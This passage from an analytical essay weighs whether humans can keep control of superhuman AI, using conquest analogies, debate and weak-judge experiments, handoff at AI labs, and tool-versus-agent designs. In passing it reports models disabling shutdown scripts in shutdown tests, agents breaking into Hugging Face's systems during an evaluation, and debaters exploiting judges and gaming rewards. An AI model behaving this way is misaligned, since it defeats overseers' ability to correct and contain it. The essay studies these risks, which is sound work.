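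The Spanish conquest of the Inca empire is a closer match in one way, because the losing side was a large, organised state. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the town of Cajamarca with 168 men and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Disease and civil war had already weakened the empire, and some of the peoples it ruled joined the Spaniards. An AI that began with few resources might also exploit divisions, recruit allies and take control of the few points through which others coordinate.

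But there is no reason to think Pizarro was more intelligent than Atahualpa, so his victory is not evidence that intelligence decides who is in control. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, argues that conquerors won with the science, technology, infrastructure and wealth their societies had built up. An AI would not start with that advantage, however intelligent it was.

One reply to Crawford is that science and wealth come from intelligence and time, so a faster mind would need less time. This is only partly true, because some of that time is spent on experiments and construction. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a new superintelligence would know only what its contemporaries know, and that major breakthroughs would still take months or years of work in the physical world. A better reply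 is that an AI might not have to build anything up, because it could take over existing computers and factories, much as Pizarro ruled through the captured emperor. The AI would still need access to those computers and factories, which superior intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also use the conquistadors in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm other nations as the Spaniards overwhelmed the Aztecs. Here people control the superintelligence and use it against other people. If the comparison works, it shows that superintelligence would give somebody enormous power, but not that the machine would have that power.

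The rule also fails in the other direction, since people lose control of things much less intelligent than themselves. Rabbits spread across Australia despite fences, poison and introduced diseases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. Speed, numbers and the ability to reproduce can matter as much as intelligence, and software may have all three.

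### States, companies and their owners

Apart from parasites such as the fungus that controls ants, the usual exception to Hinton's observation is a baby that gets its mother to do what it needs. Hinton has given this example himself. But the baby relies on its mother's wish to care for it, so the example is closer to alignment than to control.

Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, offers a better comparison. Nation states and large corporations can do things that no individual could, including enormous damage, yet people have mostly managed to steer them. DeepMind defines superintelligence by reference to organisations of this size, so the comparison is at about the right scale.

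People can oversee an organisation without understanding everything it does. Shareholders in an engine maker may know nothing about engines, but they can still read its audited accounts, tie the directors' pay to results and vote the directors out. Economists use principal-agent theory to study such arrangements, in which one party acts for another and knows more about the work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on this theory and on research into automated machinery, where people go from operating a process to supervising the system that runs it.

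These methods may work partly for reasons that don't apply to AI. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* observes that a human employee picks up the wider reasons for a task from conversation and upbringing, whereas people have to state them to an AI agent in advance. States and companies also consist of people. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders, and any of them may refuse or warn the government. Copies of one AI model might all have the same goal, so that none of them would object. A company's staff also work at about the same speed as its auditors, while an AI might work much faster than the people overseeing it.

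Citizens have kept control of some governments, but they have lost control of others to dictators many times and have sometimes taken decades to get it back. The cases where citizens kept control refute the rule that the more capable party is always in control, but they don't show how often the less capable party would keep control of an AI.

Bowkis adds that people control a powerful organisation by directing another against it. Individuals can do little to a hostile state, but their own government can impose sanctions on it, and the European Union can pass laws that bind social media companies. By analogy, people might control one AI by using another of similar ability.

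### Experiments with weaker judges

If people use one AI against another, a person must still decide which AI to believe. Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares this person to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no adult allies. Many candidates apply because the company is so valuable, and a dishonest one may do as well in the interview as an honest one.

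The child might do better by letting two candidates criticise each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a similar method for AI, called debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human participants and 100 questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each spoke three times, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, sometimes the false one, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

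The debates helped, but these judges were still not far above the 50% expected by chance. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who read a debate did better on a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Panels might make up for weak individual judges. If 101 people are each right 57.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. But judges who read the same debate may all be misled by the same argument. In the experiments, the best method for human panels was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges did not improve significantly, even with more members. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected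 it.

Single AI judges had mixed results too. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems, whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The paper compared this with a version without a critic. The score in the table averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, from 0 to 100.

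| Stronger model and judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
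| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The small changes in the second and third rows could be chance. The overall gap in ability does not explain the pattern. The gap is about nine points for both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but only the Qwen pair benefited. The two Gemini models had the largest gap and one of the largest gains. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims rather than just summarising them. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, and one critique helped nearly as much as a longer exchange. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

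It does suggest why a weaker party can sometimes supervise a stronger one. Finding the input that makes a program fail may take great skill, but anyone can run the program on that input and watch it fail. There may be no such way to check a superintelligence's advice on foreign policy or on the design of its successor.

A cooperative format may suit the weakest judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones.

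The results are less encouraging when the gap in skill is wider. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best at a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system got stronger. The gap between a superintelligence and its human judges would be larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and nobody can measure how well debate would work with a gap that large.

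Weaker supervisors can also train stronger models. Collin Burns and colleagues showed that a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels and still use abilities that the weak model lacks. People might therefore be able to train an AI for tasks they can't do well themselves, but this doesn't show that they could correct an AI that was trying to mislead them. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that used debate for training. In one, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate led to less reward gaming than ordinary training on AI feedback.

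### An obedient AI that is too fast

The judges in these experiments had time to finish reading before anything else happened. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from advanced AI, argues in the 2025 paper *Control Inversion* that people overseeing a superintelligence would not have that time. On this view, they would lose control in practice even if the system were disposed to obey.

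Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being the human chief executive of a company whose staff experience 50 hours for every hour the chief executive does. During an eight-hour night, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. A week's holiday lasts almost a year for the staff. By the time the chief executive has read a report they asked for on Monday morning, the company has moved into a different market.

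The chief executive can lose control even if the staff are loyal. As Clark (2025) summarises the story in *Import AI 435*, the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around a chief executive who is hardly ever available. They make routine decisions themselves and redefine more decisions as routine. They shorten their reports because the chief executive has no time for long ones, and so they choose what the chief executive knows. In the end the chief executive approves whatever the staff recommend, because nobody else understands the alternatives. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

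Complexity has a similar effect. If a superintelligence's plan for a power grid rests on physics that no engineer can follow, a minister asked to approve it can veto it but has no way of knowing whether to. Aguirre says meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries for it, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Speed and complexity most weaken people's ability to understand the system and override single decisions. They affect boundaries and shutdown less, because a rule such as "no payments above a million pounds" doesn't require anyone to follow each payment.

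*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes to rely on abilities of that kind. People would set the objectives, the limits and the procedures for intervening, but would not review every decision. Shareholders already do this at annual meetings. But the limits have to be right from the start, because a fast system could do a great deal within a badly drawn limit before anybody noticed.

The comparison also leaves out that operators can pause an AI and resume it without loss, or slow it down by running it on fewer chips. A chief executive can't do this to the staff. Operators could let an AI work for an hour and then spend a month studying the results, so they would lose control because of its speed only if they kept it running.

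*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* uses a simulation to argue that compulsory approvals slow the most intelligent agents most. Suppose a project takes 110 days, of which 100 are spent thinking and 10 waiting for permission. An agent that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 11 days, so it is only ten times faster overall. If regulators double the waiting time, the slow agent takes 9% longer and the fast one 91% longer. Approvals therefore limit a fast system, as long as it can't bypass them and people keep requiring them.

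Aguirre accepts that people might in theory build a superintelligence they could control, by mathematically verifying its design and expanding its abilities gradually, but thinks developers would have to reverse almost all their current priorities to do so. The argument is therefore a forecast of what will happen if developers stay on their present course, although Aguirre also describes control over superintelligence as essentially unattainable.

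### Control given away in small steps

The delay that makes approvals effective also makes them expensive, and this gives companies a reason to remove them. If people's steps take up a share h of a process and AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. Suppose AI is 100 times faster at the steps it does. The whole process then runs about 5 times faster if people keep 20% of the original work, 9 times faster if they keep 10%, 17 times faster if they keep 5%, and 100 times faster if they keep none. The last few human steps are therefore the most tempting to remove, although they may be the ones that keep people in control.

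*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI research itself. It distinguishes between delegating work, review and decisions. Delegation of work has gone furthest. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, yet its sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

People have also delegated much of the review of AI activity to AI. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. A tax office can deter fraud while auditing few returns, but its inspectors choose which returns to audit, whereas at Anthropic AI does most of the choosing.

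People have kept more of the decisions, and still set the overall direction of research and approve major steps such as releasing a model. But the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that a misaligned agent with authority over research could train successors that share its faults, or approve their release. They report that leading companies expect that, between 2027 and 2028, AI will develop its own successors without people. The companies choose what to disclose and each uses its own measures, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

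A hospital could become unable to manage without AI even though nobody decided that it should, because each step may be sensible by itself. Suppose it lets AI draw up staff rotas, then order drugs, then decide which patients doctors see first. Each step saves money, and the hospital could reverse it within weeks because its staff still know the work. Ten years later those staff have retired, and the systems rely on one another's output. The hospital still has the right to switch the systems off, but it would have to close wards to do so.

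This is passive loss of control, and it can happen without a misaligned or superintelligent AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that control "is not taken; it is given away". It also explains that careful people may take part because each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them may go faster than any of them thinks wise. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise argues that competition pushes people to delegate until they control very little.

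The main counterargument on AI Impacts' list is that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. A route planner makes many decisions about a journey, but the driver still chooses where to go. This is a good reason not to treat every delegated task as lost control. The argument is weaker once AI also proposes the goals, as it has begun to do in research.

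Delegation also doesn't have to be hard to reverse. Airlines let computers fly most of each journey and still have their pilots practise flying by hand. A hospital could keep trained staff and run one ward without AI each month. Such reserves cost money even in years when nobody needs them, and a competitor may do without them. The argument from delegation therefore depends on whether people will pay to keep the ability to take decisions back. The more intelligent the AI is, the more people give up each time they rely on themselves, but that doesn't make the ability impossible to keep.

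### Handing over on purpose

Some people think humans should deliberately hand over certain decisions. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, describes a dispute about this among AI companies. According to people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, some of its employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

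The reasoning starts from cases such as self-driving cars. If statistics show that computers kill fewer people than human drivers do, people should drive less. By the same reasoning, once AI is demonstrably better at curing disease or preventing disasters, it would be irrational and perhaps unethical to insist on human decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

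Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, answered, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wants people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus" and says it is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Posts on his team's blog give their authors' views, not the company's (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). Axios relied partly on unnamed sources, and the critics work for Anthropic's competitors, so it is hard to tell how many people at Anthropic, if any, hold the view they attack.

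The dispute conflates who makes decisions with who can change that arrangement. A passenger in a self-driving car has handed over the steering, but still has control if there is a brake within reach and they can choose another car tomorrow. Amodei's examples concern who should decide, and they would amount to loss of control only if people could no longer take the decisions back. Someone could accept the statistical argument about driving and still insist on having a brake.

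The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that human control matters even if the AI is kind. He begins with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if people are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Elon Musk recently made a similar comparison, to pet Labradors. Most researchers who worry about this try to make sure that the AI will care about people. Sparrow argues that this would not be enough, because people would still be in the position of pets, even with a kind owner.

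The argument uses Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests. The stronger party need not actually interfere. A slave whose master lets them do as they like is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

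Sparrow argues that an AI could interfere only for people's own good and still act arbitrarily, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest it, and can check it when the reasons given for it fail to convince them. An anaesthetised patient can't resist the surgeon, but both know that a court could hear a complaint afterwards. Citizens can vote a government out and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence beyond human control might patiently explain its decisions and still carry them out over people's objections.

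An AI might be built so that it could never want to harm anyone. Sparrow says this case stretches ordinary ideas about freedom to their limits, but argues that people would still depend on the AI's wishes, because it would be able to harm them if it wanted to. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake its designers had made about what people want.

If Sparrow is right, good alignment would not make up for loss of control. People who care more about their welfare than about this kind of freedom may disagree, and might choose a benevolent AI over an incompetent government they could vote out. But Sparrow does not show that people would lose control. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could defeat attempts to limit its power, an assumption it takes from the literature on superintelligence and calls "an article of faith". A superintelligence that people could restrict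 and shut down would not be their master in Pettit's sense.

### Oversight that must last

Even if people refuse to hand over control and their methods of oversight work, those methods have to keep working. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider what this would take over several thousand years.

Small yearly risks add up. In the calculation behind Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine", a 1% yearly chance of irreparable failure grew to about 63% over a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years without such a failure, people would have to keep the average risk to about one in 28,000 a year.

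Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give reasons to think the risk would stay above such a level. Most safety methods depend on something fallible, such as an operator who may be tired or a shutdown switch that may jam. There would also be many systems in many places. If each of 100 systems had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failing irreparably in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 1% a year.

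People might use AI to improve safety faster than AI becomes dangerous. The three philosophers expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, because new abilities will sometimes arrive before anyone has a safeguard for them. Suppose the yearly risk of failure is only one in 100,000 in normal times but rises to 5% in one year out of every 50. Over 1,000 years, the 20 dangerous years alone would bring the chance of failure to about 64%. Success could also create new risks, since developers who have a safe system tend to build a more powerful one, and may give up a little control for a large gain in ability.

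This is a good argument against complacency, but it should count only the failures people can't recover from, and they recover from most. It also depends on how long the danger lasts. The yearly risk may fall permanently, for example if researchers learn to verify an AI's goals or if governments stop the development of stronger systems.

Oversight is also only one of four ways the three philosophers think humanity might survive. The others are that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, that humanity bans it, and that powerful AI does not have the goal of destroying people. If each had a 50% chance of working when the ones before it had failed, the chance that all four would fail and humanity would not survive is 0.5^4, or about 6%. That figure doesn't include cases where people only lose control. People could therefore lose control of an AI and survive because it was friendly,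 which Sparrow would still count as a disaster.

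## Whether a superhuman AI can remain a tool

A superintelligence would be hardest to oversee if it acted on its own, towards goals of its own. Some researchers argue that it need not do either, and that developers could build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything but does only the tasks people set. The best versions of this position describe designs that engineers can examine, rather than just calling the AI a tool, which would prove nothing.

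### An AI that reports instead of acting

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a superintelligence would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic, then displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can choose another. The program may misinterpret a request, but it has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve.

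According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can program the system to explain the action instead of carrying it out. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. This definition of a tool is strict, because it excludes systems that act but keep to a set task.

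Karnofsky also answers several objections. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting them, with reasons. If developers use it to improve itself, they can limit the process to a set number of rounds and make it produce another tool. Someone might still build an agent to win a race for power, but Karnofsky thinks such a person would also ignore any theory of safe agents, so the remedy is security against reckless developers. He considers building an all-powerful agent much more dangerous, and would put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 highly qualified people had checked its goals.

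Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that explaining a plan already involves pursuing a goal. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended moving a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody could read. To give a useful explanation, a program has to select what to include, and its developers have to specify what makes one explanation better than another.

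Yudkowsky argues that the obvious standards for rewarding an AI's answers fail. Suppose developers reward accurate predictions, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI might reply that the patient will certainly die soon. If the patient then despairs and commits suicide, the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. If developers reward good outcomes instead, the AI might tell a useful lie. If they reward the user's happiness, it might talk the user into taking drugs.

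Google Maps has a milder form of this problem. When many drivers follow its advice, they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

How serious the problem is depends on what developers reward. Suppose, for example, that patients live ten more years on average after surgery and eight with drugs. If an AI adviser reports these figures honestly, 60% of patients choose surgery, and patients live 9.2 more years on average. If it claims that the drugs give only two years, 95% choose surgery and the average rises to 9.9. Training that rewards years of life therefore favours the lie. Developers could instead score each forecast against what happened to patients who had that treatment. The adviser would then do best by reporting eight years for the drugs, and would gain nothing by influencing the choice.

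Yudkowsky's other main point is that an AI giving superhuman answers would look much like an agent inside, because it would have to do original research and write its own code. Computer scientists needed decades of research, and new programs, to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and an AI would have to do the same kind of work to produce better answers than that. He doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain, and allows that a planning system that only advises might be the best choice. His reply shows that somebody still has to work out how to design an AI to "only make suggestions".

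### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes a large collection of AI services instead of a single superintelligent mind. Each service performs one kind of task for a client, such as translating, proving theorems, designing aircraft or defending computers, and some coordinate others. The collection could eventually do anything a general superintelligence could, because one service develops new ones.

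An AI service could have broad knowledge and still perform only a narrow task. A superhuman translator, for example, might need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to translate every text well, but it only receives a text, returns a translation and stops. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, any computing it spends on other things, such as acquiring money or copying itself, counts against it.

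Drexler also separates learning from competence. An expert who could not form new memories because of a drug could still solve hard problems. Developers can train an AI system, test it, release a fixed version that no longer learns, and build its successor separately. AI could even speed up its own progress this way, because services could automate the many tasks of AI research one by one. No system has to rewrite itself, which avoids the difficulty Gumbau Mezquita raised about checking a system that will later change.

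Drexler uses cancer research as an example. Some writers fear that a single agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. If the work were divided among separate AI services, none of them would have the job of curing cancer by whatever means work. One might model cells, another propose experiments and a third look for flaws in the proposals, while doctors and regulators decide which trials to allow.

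The services stay controllable because every task has limits on its time, information and resources. People also choose between plans. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this to how institutions sent people to the Moon. Planning teams proposed alternatives, managers chose among them, separate units carried out tasks within budgets, and monitors reported problems. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so he sees little pressure to let it choose a long-term strategy. But he expects people to hand over decisions in missile defence or high-speed trading, where delay may mean defeat.

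Under this design, people lose the convenience of giving one system an open-ended aim, such as making them rich, and then forgetting about it. Somebody has to set the tasks and judge the results. Drexler thinks this is a small loss, because finding out what people want is part of doing a job well.

The main objection is that the limits may not last, and Drexler accepts much of it. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. A collection of services that can build any service can also build an agent, and he expects someone to use it that way unless others prevent it. Services might also interact in ways that together make up an agent nobody designed.

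A bounded task does not always remove the motive to resist people, either. In Palisade's shutdown tests, the models had only a short set of maths problems to finish, yet some disabled the shutdown script. Training for efficiency would not prevent this if interfering with shutdown were the quickest way to finish. Drexler is right that a bounded task gives a system less use for power than an unbounded goal, but his argument depends on the stronger claim that developers can also make the system respect the boundary.

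### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a broadly capable system that has no goals, and they want to avoid training it with rewards for what it does in the world. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown bear can take the fish. An AI that understood that its reward was a number in a computer's memory might likewise change the number, and then try to stop people from changing it back.

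Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. The system doesn't rely on its favourite theory. It averages over the theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Here X is the question with its context, Y is a possible answer, D is the data and T is a theory. The sum runs over all theories, and P(T | D) is the weight each theory should get given the data.

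Suppose a chemical company's AI agent proposes to change how a plant mixes two solvents, and somebody asks Scientist AI whether the change will cause an explosion. Scientist AI gives 90% weight to a theory under which the chance is 0.1%, and 10% weight to another under which it is 30%. Its answer is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the company blocks any action with a risk above 1%, it will block this change. A system that relied only on its best theory would have reported 0.1%, and the company would have allowed the change.

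Scientist AI stays controllable because it lacks goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these prevents most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has few ways of acting, and is meant to have no preference about what happens. Training adjusts it to fit a fixed set of data, so it cannot raise its score by changing the world. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

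The design meets Yudkowsky's objection more directly than Karnofsky's proposal does. Given the data and the initial weights of the theories, each question has only one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer based on the effects it would have. A forecast could still influence what it predicts, for example by persuading supporters of a losing candidate to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system forecast what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

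Scientist AI is also meant to distinguish what is true from what people write. A language model that learns to imitate text may repeat a falsehood because people often write it. Scientist AI would treat the fact that someone wrote a sentence as an observation to explain. The explanation might be that the sentence is true, or that the writer was mistaken or lying.

These restrictions make Scientist AI much less convenient, because it can recommend an experiment but a person or another machine has to run it. In 2025 it was also a research plan rather than a working system, and a real network could only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that its search for theories could never be sure of having found them all. Approximation would leave the network some freedom in its answers that the ideal version doesn't have, though they expect more computing power to reduce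 the errors.

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, help people build smarter AI safely, and check what agents propose to do. They say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A developer who wanted it to check a superintelligent agent would therefore need an equally capable Scientist AI first.

Bengio and colleagues raise the strongest objection to their own proposal, Scientist AI. A user could write a program that asks Scientist AI what an agent with some goal would do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The combination would be an agent, even though Scientist AI itself has no goals. They suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions, but someone who had stolen the system could leave that copy out. The objection shows that Scientist AI's owners would have to control what other people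 connect to it, not that it would escape by itself.

### Aguirre's Tool AI

Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would be too fast and complex to oversee. He wants developers to avoid combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He takes these three words as the meaning of AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence. People are unusual in having a lot of all three, and he argues that a machine that matched or surpassed them in all three would be able to replace them and would be beyond their control.

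Tool AI lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. "Engineering the future", a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, gives the examples of an auction-bidding program, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which is very capable but plays only Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier. Developers can also combine several limited systems into a stronger one that people still supervise.

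Tool AI stays controllable because of the property it lacks, but Aguirre doesn't rely on that alone. He also wants people to make the important decisions and developers to guarantee the limits on whatever a system does by itself. A guarantee would give the probability of failure as a number, with a reason to believe it, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. The reason might be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for larger ones.

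He admits that Tool AI would take longer to cure diseases and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can wait until a more powerful system is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas they might not survive a rushed attempt. This understates the harm to people who are already ill, some of whom would die waiting.

The main objection is that autonomy is easy to add. A general and very capable system that only answers questions already has two of the three properties, and the same kind of program that turns Scientist AI into an agent would add the third, autonomy. Aguirre himself calls Tool AI, his own design, "(probably, in principle) manageable", at least while it stays about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since built much more powerful systems, so his reassurance applies to fewer of those now in use.

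The Tool AI design also has limited relevance to superintelligence, which Aguirre wants nobody to build for now, because most Tool AI would fall short of it. The exception is a passive system that outperformed people in virtually every domain, which would be superintelligent by Good's, Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions because none of them requires autonomy.

### The proof of the local smoothing conjecture

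An AI system has now shown superhuman ability in mathematics while working on a task people had set. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn round, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version followed the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

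In finding the proof, the models surpassed every mathematician who had worked on the problem, and people did not lose control of them as a result. Such a proof takes a long chain of reasoning that nobody directs step by step, so the models may have worked much as agents do. But people supplied the problem, and the models produced a text that people could use or ignore. A system can therefore work like an agent and still be a tool if the scope of its work is limited. Yudkowsky was right that superhuman answers would require original research, but in this case the research stayed within the task.

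Mathematical answers are also unusually easy for the weaker party to check. A mathematician who doubts the proof can run the Lean checker, which is far less intelligent than the models but whose result doesn't depend on how persuasively the proof is written. The mathematician only has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture from 1991. Yudkowsky worried about a different kind of answer, such as a DNA sequence that an AI says will cure cancer. A doctor could not confirm the cure by checking the reasoning, and a trial might harm patients before it gave a result.

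The case is good evidence that a system can be better than people at something and still remain under their control. Chess programs were already evidence of that, and this proof extends the point to creative research. It is much weaker evidence about a system that is better at everything. Such a system would also be superhuman at breaking into computers and misleading its supervisors, which would give it ways to leave its task that no chess program has. People would have to rely on it not trying to leave, or on barriers that would hold if it did.

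One success is also weak evidence of how often a system would stray from its task, and even a small risk on each task adds up over many. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in an evaluation people had set up, so a human-assigned task does not by itself keep a system within its limits.

### Why agents may outcompete tools

Even if developers can build superhuman tools, they may prefer to build agents. Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

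The argument about usefulness starts from what customers want. A traveller, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. As AI gets faster and better, the person who approves its suggestions causes a larger share of the delays and mistakes. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

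Branwen's less obvious argument is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Testing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, but starting at 500 and halving the remaining range after each result takes only ten. An AI that chooses its own data can reduce the amount it needs in a similar way. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results.

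Branwen adds a short proof that agents can never perform worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only report, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it performs better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

Agents can match tools at a task, but buyers also care about risk. A hospital might prefer a slightly worse system if it could be sure that the system would never change a prescription. The argument that agents learn better by acting supports only limited autonomy. A program that selects its next measurement doesn't need access to a bank account, and AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of acting while confining the actions to a laboratory or simulation. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of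 agents, but expects the pressure to build them to continue.

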